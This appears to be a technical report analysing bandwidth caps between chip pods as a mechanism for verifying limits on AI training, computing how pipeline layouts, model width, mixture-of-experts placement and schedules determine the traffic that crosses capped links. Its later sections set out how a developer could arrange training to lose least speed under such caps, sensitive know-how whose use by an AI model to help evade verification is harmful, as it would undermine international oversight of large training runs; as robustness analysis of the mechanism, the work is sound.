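# Pipeline parallelism and activation compression under per-link bandwidth limits

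## Bandwidth caps between groups of chips, and what training sends across them

A bandwidth cap between groups of AI chips is a proposed way of checking that a data centre serves existing AI models and does not train large new ones. The operator arranges the chips in small groups called pods. Chips in the same pod exchange data at full speed, but the connection from a pod to anything outside it carries very little data. Serving a finished model (inference) needs little outside traffic because the inputs and outputs are text. Training a large model normally takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a low enough cap should make it impractically slow. States that had agreed to limit training could then check each other's compliance without inspecting code, data or models.

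Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research institute RAND introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed set as a pod whose chips are authorised to connect only to one another. The chips would test themselves for altered firmware or extra connections, and stop working if they found any. The paper also sketches a looser version, in which a regulator can raise or lower a cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. A fixed set is hard to repair, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the pod cannot accept new ones.

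Kulp's version builds the restriction in at manufacture. Scher and Thiergart (2024) proposed a retrofit for chips already in use: networking equipment with a physical switch that gives a pod either ordinary data-centre bandwidth, such as 400 gigabits per second, or very little, such as 1 megabit per second. Inspectors and cameras could confirm the switch's position. The switch is also easy to flip back, so a state that leaves the agreement quickly regains its training cluster. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a small software prototype of the mechanism and measured real traffic with it.

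A cap of this kind slows training but does not prevent it. The natural measure of the slowdown is the recovered fraction, which is training speed under the cap divided by the speed of an uncapped baseline. The baseline trains the same model on the same number and type of chips, with ordinary data-centre networking. Scher and Thiergart aimed for a recovered fraction of roughly a hundredth. Whether a given cap achieves that depends on how much data training must send across the capped links, which varies enormously with how the engineers lay out the training.

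### Training, and why it takes many chips

Proposals for caps base much of their arithmetic on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published how it trained the model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training, arranged in 126 successive layers. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

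In the forward pass, the model turns each token into a vector of 16,384 numbers, which each layer transforms in turn. The vectors passed between layers are called activations. After the last layer, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training software compares these with the actual next token to compute the loss, which measures the size of the error.

The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and calculates how the loss would change if each number along the way changed a little. It produces weight gradients, which give a correction for every parameter, and activation gradients. The activation gradients are vectors of the same size as the activations, and each layer passes them back to the layer before it. An optimiser then updates the parameters using the weight gradients, and the next batch of text begins. Meta's batches held about 16 million tokens,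 and the whole run took close to a million updates.

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give the size of each kind of data:

- activations: B × T × d × s bytes
- weight gradients: P × s bytes

Here B is the number of text sequences, T the number of tokens in each, d the length of the vector, P the number of parameters and s the bytes per number, usually two. The second formula does not depend on the amount of text, and most methods for training across slow links exploit this.

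One chip has too little memory for this job and would take too long. An Nvidia H100, the chip (or GPU) that Meta used, holds 80 gigabytes (GB). Llama's parameters alone take 810 GB at 16 bits each, and the optimiser needs memory for its own data. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, Lucid Computing's 2026 design for capped pods, cites the conventional count of about 16 bytes per parameter, which brings the total to 6.5 terabytes. That would fill 81 H100s, not counting activations. The run also took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and each H100 performed about 400 trillion a second, so one chip would have needed some 3,000 years.

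### Four ways of dividing the work

Engineers divide training among chips in four basic ways and usually combine them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) argues that there are no others. Matrix multiplications make up nearly all the work, and a single one can be split only by data parallelism and tensor parallelism. Any further division has to give different multiplications to different chips, either from successive layers (pipeline parallelism) or from within the same layer (expert parallelism).

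**Data parallelism** gives each copy of the model, or replica, its own share of the batch, and after every update step all replicas must have the same new parameters. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025) describes the usual method, an all-reduce, which leaves every replica with the combined result from all of them. For Llama, each replica must send at least 810 GB and receive at least 810 GB per update. This minimum assumes a central server does the averaging; the common scheme of passing data around a ring moves nearly twice as much. Meta also sent its weight gradients as 32-bit numbers for numerical stability, which doubles their size again.

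**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's matrices across several chips, which compute parts of the same result and then add them together. They usually do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. Over 126 layers, each token requires 504 exchanges of a 32,768-byte vector, or about 16.5 megabytes. In Meta's run, each replica handled 131,072 tokens per batch, which comes to 2.2 terabytes, more than the weight gradients. This data also moves in thousands of small pieces, and the next computation generally has to wait for each one. Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside a single server of eight GPUs.

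**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and each token passes through a few of them. When the experts are on different chips, each such layer has to send a token's vector to its experts and send the results back, in both the forward and backward passes. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compares these two exchanges with tensor parallelism's all-reduce and finds that they send at most as much data when the experts occupy only a few groups of chips. The volume can be much lower if experts that are often active for the same token are placed in the same group. Once the experts occupy many more groups than a token has active experts, spreading them further adds little traffic. Expert parallelism sends less data than tensor parallelism, but it still sends activations at every mixture-of-experts layer.

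Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a consecutive block of layers, called a stage. The groups exchange data only at stage boundaries, sending activations forward and activation gradients back. Each batch is split into microbatches so that later stages can start before earlier ones have finished the whole batch. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) lists the main overheads as the transfers themselves and the "bubble", the time a stage sits idle waiting for its next input.

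Each token in a Llama-sized model requires sending 32,768 bytes in each direction across one boundary. A replica's share of the batch is 131,072 tokens, which comes to 4.3 GB each way, about 190 times less than the weight gradients. This gap shrinks as the batch grows, because activation traffic increases with the number of tokens and weight-gradient traffic does not. The two are equal at about 25 million tokens per update. A pipeline that spans several pods also processes more tokens per second than one pod would, so its boundaries have to carry correspondingly more data per second.

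Meta combined 8-way tensor parallelism with 16 pipeline stages, which put one replica on 128 GPUs, and ran 128 replicas. (Meta's engineers use "pod" differently, for a block of 3,072 GPUs.) It placed data parallelism outermost, on the slowest part of the network, because that traffic tolerates delay. Chips can fetch weights ahead of time and send gradients while they compute. Under a severe bandwidth cap, the volume of traffic matters more than delay, so the boundary between pipeline stages becomes the better place for the slow link.

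### Weight gradients against text

Scher and Thiergart based their cap on data parallelism, with a pod of 128 H100s holding one replica as in Meta's run. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. A pod's share of a batch therefore needs 131,072 × 6 × 405 billion operations, and 128 chips at 400 trillion operations a second finish it in 6.2 seconds. In that time the pod must send 810 GB of weight gradients and receive as much:

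810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

As a check, at 6.2 seconds per update the full run would take about 70 days, and it actually took around 60. Ordinary networking has ample bandwidth for the weight gradients. With a 400-gigabit connection each, 128 GPUs can in principle move 6,400 GB/s, and the gradients use about 2% of that.

For inference, Meta had measured 16 GPUs reading prompts at about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 tokens per second on 128 GPUs. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so 17 bits are enough to identify a token, and the text going into the pod amounts to 85 kilobytes per second. Text comes out even more slowly. The weight gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times the bandwidth of the text.

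Although the gap is real, a cap just below 131 GB/s would be too high, because published training methods need far less. Scher and Thiergart allowed for replicas that take 100 local steps (steps taken alone before synchronising) and compress their weight gradients 100-fold, which together reduce the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. They then lowered the figure by another factor of roughly a hundred to get the slowdown they wanted, giving 0.125 MB/s, or 1 megabit per second. They acknowledged that the multiplication is rough. The compression result came from fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), and the two savings may not fully multiply when combined.

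I would not read the 1.5 million as the safety margin for pipelines either.

An activation vector in Llama takes 262,144 bits, about 15,000 times the 17 bits needed for the token it represents. The ratio of weight gradients to text is a hundred times larger.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin repeat the calculation for DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Its weight gradients come to 1.34 terabytes per update, or 134 GB/s each way if an update takes ten seconds. They also measured traffic between two connected servers with two A100 GPUs each. Training averaged about 1 GB/s between the servers in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB/s in others, while text inference stayed near 10 KB/s. They acknowledge that results from four GPUs and small models are weak evidence about a production cluster, but there is little doubt that training sends more data between servers than inference does.

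### The limits proposed so far

Proposals mix bits and bytes, which differ by a factor of eight, so the table gives both.

| Proposal | Mb/s | MB/s | Group of chips | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 1 | 0.125 | 128 H100s | Hard |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 8 | 1 | Server with 2 A100s, in the test | Hard, with averaged alerts as an alternative |
| Lucid Computing | 1,000 | 125 | Rack of 72 GPUs | Average over 60 seconds |
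| Scher and colleagues | 25,000 | 3,125 | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Part of a definition, not a cap |

Much of the thousandfold spread among the three actual caps comes from different assumptions about how much bandwidth inference needs. Serving has become faster since Meta's measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put current throughput for DeepSeek-R1 at up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU. At two bytes per token, that comes to 1.4 MB/s for a 72-GPU pod, which is 11 times the 1 Mb/s cap and would also exceed their own 1 MB/s limit unless the operator compressed the text. Images need more bandwidth than text, and in their test, one image request every two seconds already produced peaks of 700 kilobytes per second. They suggest starting at 1 to 10 Mb/s and negotiating a higher cap if an operator can show a need for it.

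Lucid Computing based its cap on the busiest legitimate pod it could model, a rack that reads at most 450,000 tokens per second. That is 1.8 MB/s of raw text, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and protocol overhead. Requests full of images raise it to between 30 and 60 MB/s. The cap is about twice the worst case, at 125 MB/s, or about 14 Mb/s per GPU. The design also includes a router that assigns requests to pods at random, which makes pipelines harder to run. Lucid estimates a slowdown of at least 350-fold for a model ten times the size of today's largest. These numbers come from an appendix that Lucid generated with an AI research tool, and the company has not yet built the system.

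Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the 25 Gb/s figure in a draft treaty to help decide which chips count as one cluster. Chips form a "networked cluster" if they share a site, work together over a network, or have more than 25 Gb/s of total bandwidth between separate machines. A cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s falls under monitoring. The treaty's drafters chose 25 Gb/s because it exceeds the speed of internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident, but they also wanted a figure low enough to hinder training spread over several small clusters. US export controls on chips with fast links had already used bandwidth as a criterion. So had Executive Order 14110, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026)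 describes as combining a computing threshold with 100 Gb/s of networking until it was revoked in January 2025.

Whether a limit is hard or averaged matters most for loading models. Under a hard limit of 1 Mb/s, loading Llama's 810 GB onto a pod would take 75 days; at 1 MB/s, it would take more than nine. Scher and Thiergart therefore envisaged short periods of full bandwidth, for instance once every 48 hours. At Lucid's average limit of 7.5 GB per minute, the same transfer takes under two hours. Because this limit is an average, a pod can also send each minute's allowance in a burst, as fast as the equipment permits. Bursts don't increase the total a training run can send, but they may reduce how long a pipeline stage waits for each microbatch.

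The scope of the cap matters just as much. A link cap limits the rate in each direction between two pods, while an uplink cap limits a pod's entire external connection. Lucid's is an uplink cap. Scher and Thiergart write of a limit between pods, but they count everything a pod sends or receives in their arithmetic, so theirs is best read as an uplink cap too. With only two servers, as in the prototype, the two kinds of cap are the same.

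With 128 pods, an uplink cap of 1 Mb/s allows each pod to send 1 Mb/s in total, whereas a link cap of 1 Mb/s allows it to send 127 Mb/s, 1 Mb/s to each of the other pods. Data parallelism can use all those links at once by having each pod average a different slice of the parameters. A middle pipeline stage sends activations to one neighbour and activation gradients to the other, so a link cap gives it only twice the throughput of an uplink cap of the same size.

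## Placing pipeline stages so that only activations cross a capped link

The layout that best suits capped pods puts one pipeline stage in each pod. Tensor and expert parallelism stay inside the pod, where the links are fast. Weight gradients also stay inside, because no other pod in the pipeline holds the same layers. The capped links then carry only activations and activation gradients.

Engineers worked out this arrangement for ordinary clusters, where the links between servers are slower than the links inside them. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) compared the traffic of tensor and pipeline parallelism, and on that basis recommended using tensor parallelism up to the number of GPUs in a server and pipeline stages beyond that. With tensor parallelism over t devices, each device sends the equivalent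 of 8(t − 1)/t vectors per layer for each token. If all 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B were split this way across four pods, each pod would send 756 vectors per token, compared with two for a pod in the middle of a pipeline.

Chen, Kubicek and colleagues (2025), in *CrossPipe*, came to a similar conclusion about training spread over several data centres. For the long-distance links they considered only pipeline and data parallelism.

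Interleaving, a common refinement that Meta and Narayanan's team both used, does harm under a cap. It gives each group of GPUs several separate blocks of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10. This shortens the bubble, but each microbatch then visits each group several times, so traffic between groups grows in proportion to the number of blocks per group. In their simulations of two data centres, Chen and colleagues counted six crossings per microbatch for an interleaved schedule and two for a plain one. Engineers can still interleave among the servers inside a pod, where the extra traffic matters little.

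### One microbatch, there and back

The following example uses Llama's shape and four pods of 128 H100s, with each GPU sustaining 400 trillion operations per second (400 TFLOP/s). Each pod holds about a quarter of the layers, or 101 billion parameters. A microbatch is one sequence of 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of its training.

The first pod converts a microbatch's tokens to vectors and runs them through its layers, which takes 32 milliseconds. The result is 8,192 vectors of 16,384 numbers each, or 268 MB at two bytes per number. The pod stores what it will need for the backward pass, sends the vectors to the second pod and begins the next microbatch. The second and third pods do the same with their own layers.

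The fourth pod runs the last layers, computes the loss and starts the backward pass immediately. It adds its weight gradients to a running total inside the pod and sends the activation gradients, another 268 MB, back to the third pod. A backward pass takes about 65 milliseconds per pod. Once the first pod has finished its backward pass for every microbatch in the batch, all four pods update their parameters. Before the update, training software usually also limits the overall size of the weight gradients, which requires each pod to share a single number.

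The 268 MB figure is correct only if each vector crosses the link once. Under tensor parallelism, all eight GPUs in a server hold identical copies of a layer's output, and a simple implementation sends all eight copies. Narayanan and colleagues had each GPU send a different eighth of the vector, and the receiving GPUs reassembled it over their fast internal links. Without this split, the pods in the example would need eight times the bandwidth.

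### The link rate for full speed

A pipeline runs at full speed if each link can carry a microbatch's data in the time a pod needs to compute on it. The required rate follows from three quantities:

- A pod performs F operations per second.
- Each token costs 6n operations, where n is the number of parameters in the stage that the token uses.
- Each token sends b × d bytes across the boundary in each direction, where d is the length of the vector and b the bytes per number.

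The pod therefore processes F/(6n) tokens per second, and the link needs

R = F·b·d / (6n) bytes per second in each direction.

The 6 comes from counting the operations in matrix multiplications. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* derives four for the backward pass, because each forward matrix multiplication leads to two more of the same size, one for each set of gradients. Some training runs save memory by repeating the forward pass just before the backward pass, which raises the 6 to 8. The pod then processes a quarter fewer tokens per second, so the link can be a quarter slower.

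For the four pods, F is 128 × 400 trillion, or 5.12 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, and the formula gives:

| Quantity | Running example |
|---|---|
| Chips | 4 pods of 128 H100s |
| Parameters per stage (n) | 101 billion |
| Data per token, each direction | 32,768 bytes |
| Uncapped speed | about 84,000 tokens/s |
| Rate per link, each direction | about 22 Gb/s (2.8 GB/s) |
| Uplink of a middle pod, each direction | about 44 Gb/s (5.5 GB/s) |

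The last row applies under an uplink cap. A middle pod's traffic to both neighbours must fit within that cap, while the two end pods have only one neighbour each.

All three caps proposed so far, from 1 Mb/s to 1,000 Mb/s, are far below 22 Gb/s. Below that rate, the links limit the pipeline's throughput, which in tokens per second equals the capped rate divided by 32,768 bytes per token. The 25 Gb/s threshold that helps define a networked cluster in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues happens to lie between the link rate and the uplink rate.

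The formula gives a minimum bandwidth. Chen and colleagues simulated Llama 3 405B on 8,192 GPUs divided between two data centres, assuming 500 TFLOP/s per GPU. The formula gives 55 GB/s between the data centres for this setup. At 64 GB/s, their simulated run was still 1.3 times slower than the same run in one data centre, because microbatches also wait while the pipeline fills and empties and while earlier transfers finish. Latencies between 4 and 128 milliseconds made little difference.

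### How much this saves over data parallelism

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates that step-by-step data parallelism needs 131 GB/s per pod in each direction. The pipeline needs 2.8 GB/s per link, which is 47 times less.

That advantage shrinks as the batch grows. The 131 GB/s figure is for 128 pods sharing a batch, which leaves each pod 6.2 seconds of work between exchanges. If four pods shared Meta's full batch of 16 million tokens, each would compute for 199 seconds between exchanges and need about 4 GB/s. For a few pods with a very large batch, the two methods therefore need nearly equal bandwidth, and under an uplink cap data parallelism may send slightly less.

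The simulation by Chen and colleagues falls in this range because their two data centres shared a batch of about 16.8 million tokens. With a 4 GB/s link, the pipeline was 3.05 times faster than data parallelism, and the difference became negligible above 1,024 GB/s. They assumed that the data-parallel transfer could not overlap with computation, an assumption that favours the pipeline.

The saving is greater in larger clusters, but it is also harder to achieve. When Narayanan and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100 GPUs arranged as six pipelines, they measured 892 GB/s of pipeline traffic and 13 TB/s of data-parallel traffic between the two halves of the cluster. A cluster with more than one pipeline has to average weight gradients between pipelines, and in capped pods that traffic would again cross the capped links.

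### The square-cube law

Larger models need less bandwidth per unit of computation. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, named this the square-cube law, after Galileo's principle that an object's volume grows faster than its surface. In their simplest version, each pipeline stage multiplies two n × n matrices. This takes on the order of n³ operations, but only the n² numbers in the result have to cross the network.

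In a language model, the corresponding quantity is the width d. A standard layer has about 12d² parameters, according to Narayanan and colleagues, and 126 such layers at Llama's width give 406 billion. If a pod holds ℓ layers, then n is 12d²ℓ, and the link rate becomes

R = F·b / (72·d·ℓ).

Doubling the model's width quadruples the compute per layer but only doubles the size of each activation vector, so the pod needs half the link rate. Doubling the number of layers per pod also halves the required rate.

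Chen and colleagues list the widths and sizes of several published models. The table below applies the formula to three of them, each split evenly over the four example pods. It assumes the chips sustain 400 TFLOP/s on all three, which is high for the smaller two.

| Model | Width (d) | Parameters | Uncapped tokens/s | Rate per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 7.2 billion | 4.7 million | 309 Gb/s |
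| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 32.8 billion | 1.0 million | 85 Gb/s |
| Llama 3 405B | 16,384 | 405 billion | 84,000 | 22 Gb/s |

On the same chips, a per-link bandwidth cap slows small models more than large ones, which is a drawback if the cap is meant to stop large training runs.

Ryabinin and colleagues tested the law by placing one layer on each of 12 servers, each with one V100 GPU, and limiting the connections to 500 Mb/s. The GPUs were busy 18% of the time at the width of BERT's base model (768), 32% at a width of 4,096, and 82% at GPT-3's width of 12,288. GPU use rose with width, as the law predicts, but the sizes of the increases don't fit it. Widening the vector more than fivefold, from 768 to 4,096, roughly halved the idle time per unit of work, while widening it threefold, from 4,096 to 12,288, cut that idle time about tenfold. Two likely reasons are that GPUs handle small matrices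 inefficiently, and that a transfer causes no idle time if it takes no longer than the computation it overlaps with.

The law also holds for tensor parallelism, but layers must be much wider than in pipeline parallelism before slow links become practical. Ryabinin and colleagues estimated that splitting layers across 500 Mb/s links would become practical only at widths above 65,536, four times Llama's.

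### Faster chips and smaller pods

The link rate a pod needs rises in proportion to F, because a pod with chips twice as fast processes twice as many tokens per second and every token still needs 32,768 bytes in each direction. A cap fixed in megabits per second therefore reduces the throughput of newer chips by a larger fraction than that of older ones. When the link is the bottleneck, old and new pods process the same number of tokens per second, and the faster chips are idle for more of the time.

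Making pods smaller does not change the required rate if the total number of chips stays the same. If the model is split evenly across sixteen pods of 32 chips, each pod has a quarter of the computing power and a quarter of the parameters that each larger pod had. Because F and n shrink by the same factor, R remains 22 Gb/s. Tokens still cross every boundary at the rate the whole pipeline processes them, but there are more boundaries and more stages to keep supplied.

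Eight pods of 128 chips would train the same model twice as fast without a cap, but would need 44 Gb/s per link. Under a fixed cap below that rate, adding the extra pods does not speed up training. A developer with more chips would do better to train a larger model or run a second pipeline.

Developers have increased model size and the number of chips together. Narayanan and colleagues tested models ranging from 1.7 billion to 1,008 billion parameters, a factor of 593, while width grew by a factor of 11. On that trend, a model ten times larger on ten times as many chips needs links a little over twice as fast.

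### Uneven stages

The slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline, so the pods need nearly equal amounts of work. Llama's 126 layers do not divide evenly by four. The last pod also turns the final vectors into probabilities for 128,000 possible tokens, which takes about two-thirds as much computation as a layer. If the pods get 32, 32, 31 and 31 layers, the busiest does about 1% more work than the average.

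An uneven split of layers matters more when each stage has fewer of them. With two layers in each pod, one extra layer would make a stage 50% slower. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a pipeline of 16 stages with about eight layers each, in which the last stage slowed down the rest and the first needed the most memory. Meta fixed this by removing one layer from each of those two stages.

The boundary vector has the same length after every layer, so engineers can move layers between pods without changing the traffic. Chen and colleagues suggest using this freedom to give more layers to pods with faster chips.

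### Memory for microbatches in flight

A pod has to keep data from each microbatch's forward pass until the activation gradients come back. Narayanan and colleagues note that, with fast links and the usual schedule, the number of microbatches waiting is at most the number of stages. The first of the four example pods would hold data for four microbatches.

Slow links make a microbatch take longer to travel to the last pod and back. At 22 Gb/s, sending a microbatch across one boundary takes 97 milliseconds, the same time a pod spends on its forward and backward work. The round trip from the first pod takes six transfers plus the work of all four pods, or ten periods of 97 milliseconds. If the first pod starts one microbatch in each period, it has ten in flight.

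If the link is even slower, the pod starts new microbatches less often, and the number in flight falls back towards six.

Each example pod has room for ten microbatches. It has 10.2 TB of memory, and its parameters, gradients and optimiser data take 1.6 TB at 16 bytes per parameter. If the pod stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest, a microbatch takes 8.6 GB, and ten take 86 GB. Storing all the intermediate results would take very roughly 15 to 20 times as much, which still fits. Memory is a tighter constraint when each chip holds a much larger share of the model, or when training on very long texts.

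Chen and colleagues measured how much the additional memory helps. They trained a model with layers the size of Llama 3 70B's on a supercomputer, adding artificial delays to imitate two data centres. The latency and the transfer time were each twice as long as a stage's forward computation. With ordinary memory limits, their best schedule of this type took 0.196 seconds per microbatch. When they doubled both the activation memory and the number of microbatches in the batch, it took 0.147 seconds, compared with 0.118 seconds without any delay. The additional microbatches also spread the time spent filling and emptying the pipeline over more work, so the additional memory explains only part of the speedup.

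### Mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts model, n in the formula counts only the parameters the model uses for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and its vectors have 7,168 numbers. At the same 400 TFLOP/s per chip, the four example pods would process about 920,000 tokens per second, and each link would need 106 Gb/s, almost five times the bandwidth Llama needs. However, mixture-of-experts models seldom use chips as efficiently.

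Pipelines look better than data parallelism for mixture-of-experts models. Every expert adds weight gradients, whether or not a given token uses it, but experts don't lengthen the activation vector that crosses a stage boundary. Chen and colleagues compared the number of parameters with the number of activations that cross a boundary when 128 replicas each process one sequence. The ratio of parameters to activations is about 24 for Llama and 182 for DeepSeek-V3.

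These figures assume that all of a layer's experts are in the same pod. If they occupy several pods, tokens must cross capped links at every such layer. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* gives formulas for the simplest case, in which each token goes to one expert. In that case, spreading L layers of experts over N pods produces (L − 1)/N times the traffic of a pipeline over the same pods. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 mixture-of-experts layers, so the factor is about 14 for four pods.

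Actual models send more, because each token goes to several experts. *X-MoE* (2025) reports that when several of a token's experts are on the same remote server, existing software sends a separate copy of the vector for each expert, although one copy would be enough.

This traffic takes up much of the training time even on ordinary networks. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), the exchanges take around 20% of DeepSeek-V3's training time before optimisation when its experts sit on 64 GPUs with fast direct links, and between 40% and 60% when the GPUs are in separate servers of eight. Engineers usually run such transfers at the same time as computation, but *HybridEP* (2025) points out that this achieves little over slow links, where the transfer takes much longer than the computation. *HybridEP* instead moves some of the experts to the tokens.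 Under limited bandwidth, it ran up to 5.6 times faster than existing systems, which perform poorly in that setting. Keeping each layer's experts together avoids sending this traffic over slow links at all.

A pod of 128 H100s can hold about 640 billion parameters with their optimiser data, if it leaves no room for activations. One layer of DeepSeek-V3 has roughly 12 billion parameters, so even a pod of eight H100s could hold three such layers. Developers would therefore need to split a layer's experts across pods for lack of memory only if the layers were far larger or the pods very small. They may split them sooner for efficiency, since they sometimes spread experts over many chips to give each chip larger batches of work.

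### Deep, narrow models

For a model of fixed size, the link rate is proportional to the width, so a developer training under a cap could reduce the width and add layers to keep the parameter count the same. The number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width, so halving the width requires four times as many layers. Halving the width of a 405-billion-parameter model to 8,192 would increase its layers from 126 to 504 and reduce the rate needed per link from 22 Gb/s to 11 Gb/s.

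Unlike training over capped links, uncapped training favours wider models with fewer layers. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* finds that such models would allow much larger training runs, because layers have to run one after another, while many chips can share the work of a wide layer. A very deep model would therefore lose some speed inside the pods as well.

The evidence on the quality of deeper, narrower models is mostly unfavourable. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters. At the largest size, loss was 0.12 nats per token higher with 64 layers than with 32. The deeper model was 7% smaller, which should explain little of that difference. Its activation vectors would have been about 30% shorter, a modest saving in traffic for a large loss in quality. The paper's fitted trends also suggest that width should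 grow 2.8 times faster than depth as training budgets increase.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) models the loss more simply, as the sum of one part inversely proportional to width and another inversely proportional to depth. Minimising this sum for a fixed number of parameters gives a constant ratio of width to depth, at which width contributes twice as much loss as depth. It follows that halving the width from the optimum and using four times the layers would raise the shape-dependent part of the loss by about 42%, while narrowing by 30% and doubling the layers would raise it by about 11%. The two papers disagree about how the best shape changes with size, but in both, moving far from that shape raises the loss.

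Changes to the connections between layers could weaken this objection. *DepthBench* (2026) tests such designs on models ranging from shallow and wide to deep and narrow, with a fixed number of parameters. *Depth Memory* (2026) used the same tests for a new design. At 400 million parameters, the design worked best with moderate shapes, but at 1.6 billion it kept improving as the models became deeper and narrower, and it beat the other designs at every shape tested. These models are hundreds of times smaller than Llama. A design of this kind also saves bandwidth only if it does not pass extra data from layer to layer.

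Scher and Thiergart considered a more extreme case, a pipeline of 128 pods under their 1 Mb/s cap. With vectors of 5,000 numbers, it would process 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if compression reduced the traffic 100-fold. Meta's run processed 2.6 million tokens per second, so they concluded that training would be about 2,000 times slower even with compression. This comparison overstates the effect of the cap, because their model is 128 times deeper than Llama and would be slow on any network. If each pod held 405 billion parameters, the same chips would process about 21,000 tokens per second without a cap, so a capped rate of 1,250 would be about 17 times slower. However, such a model would have about 16,000 layers, and none of the studies above provides evidence that it would learn well.

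Some recent designs increase boundary traffic. Hyper-connections replace the single vector that passes between layers with several parallel ones, usually four, and let the model learn how to mix them. The computation per layer hardly changes. In *mHC*, a DeepSeek paper that presents a more stable version of the method, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) note that it multiplies pipeline traffic by the number of vectors. In the running example, four vectors would raise the required rate from 22 to 88 Gb/s per link. The method added only 6.7% to training time on DeepSeek's network after careful optimisation. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on another language model, describes a modified version that also uses four vectors.

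A developer working under a cap could leave out hyper-connections and give up little. In a test Xie and colleagues report, the original version of hyper-connections lowered the loss by 0.027, less than a quarter of what Fahim and Karim's deeper model lost.

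## Schedules that hide slow transfers or stop waiting for them

A link rate of 22 Gb/s keeps the four example pods at full speed only if each pod always has a microbatch ready to work on. That depends on the schedule, the order in which the pods run the forward and backward passes of their microbatches. Under a synchronous schedule, every microbatch in a batch finishes before any pod updates its parameters, so training gives the same result as it would on one large machine. Under an asynchronous schedule, pods update without waiting for one another, and some gradients are out of date by the time the pods apply them.

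### Idle time at the start and end of a batch

GPipe (2019) has the simplest synchronous schedule. All the microbatches go forward through the pipeline, and then all of them go backward. The last pod sits idle until the first microbatch reaches it, and again after it finishes its backward passes, while earlier pods are still working. This idle time, called the bubble, is easy to calculate if transfers take no time.

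Let P be the number of stages, M the number of microbatches in a batch, and c the time a stage spends on the forward and backward passes of one microbatch. A single microbatch needs P × c to go through every stage in both directions. The other M − 1 follow at intervals of c, so the batch takes (M + P − 1) × c. Each stage works for M × c of that time, which leaves

idle share = (P − 1) / (M + P − 1).

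In the running example, c is 97 milliseconds. Each of Meta's replicas processed 131,072 tokens per update, or 16 microbatches of 8,192 tokens. With four pods and 16 microbatches, the idle share is 3/19, or 16%, so each pod works for 1.55 seconds and is idle for 0.29 seconds. If the four pods process Meta's whole batch of 16 million tokens, there are 2,048 microbatches and the idle share falls to 0.15%. A longer pipeline needs more microbatches to stay busy. With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the stages are idle 48% of the time.

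Papers often give the bubble as idle time divided by working time, or (P − 1)/M, as *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (2023) does. With four pods and 16 microbatches, this is 19%.

The one-forward-one-backward schedule (1F1B) has the same bubble as GPipe but needs less memory. The first microbatch starts its backward pass as soon as it reaches the last stage, and each stage then alternates between forward and backward passes. 1F1B therefore stores data for at most P microbatches at once, whereas GPipe stores data for all M.

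### Schedules with smaller bubbles

Narayanan and colleagues calculate that interleaving with v blocks of layers per pod divides the bubble by v, but it also multiplies the traffic between pods by v. With two blocks per pod and 16 microbatches, the example pods would be idle for 146 milliseconds per batch instead of 291, and the batch would finish 8% sooner. However, each link would need 44 Gb/s instead of 22. If the links stay at 22 Gb/s, interleaving halves the pipeline's top speed, which outweighs the 8% saving.

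Zero-bubble schedules shrink the bubble without sending more data. They split the backward pass into computing the activation gradients, which the previous pod is waiting for, and computing the weight gradients, which aren't needed until the weight update. A pod can therefore send the activation gradients early and compute the weight gradients when it would otherwise be idle.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the bubble of one such schedule as (P − 1)(f + b − 2w), where f is the time for a forward pass, b the time for a full backward pass and w the part of b spent on weight gradients. If b = 2f and w = f, the bubble is a third as long as 1F1B's.

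DeepSeek designed DualPipe for a model whose experts were spread over several servers. Exchanging data between those servers took about as long as the computation. DualPipe feeds half of the microbatches into each end of the pipeline. It pairs one microbatch's forward pass with another's backward pass, so the chips can compute on one while the other's data is in transit. The schedule's bubble is (P/2 − 1)(f&b + b − 3w), where f&b is the time for such a pair.

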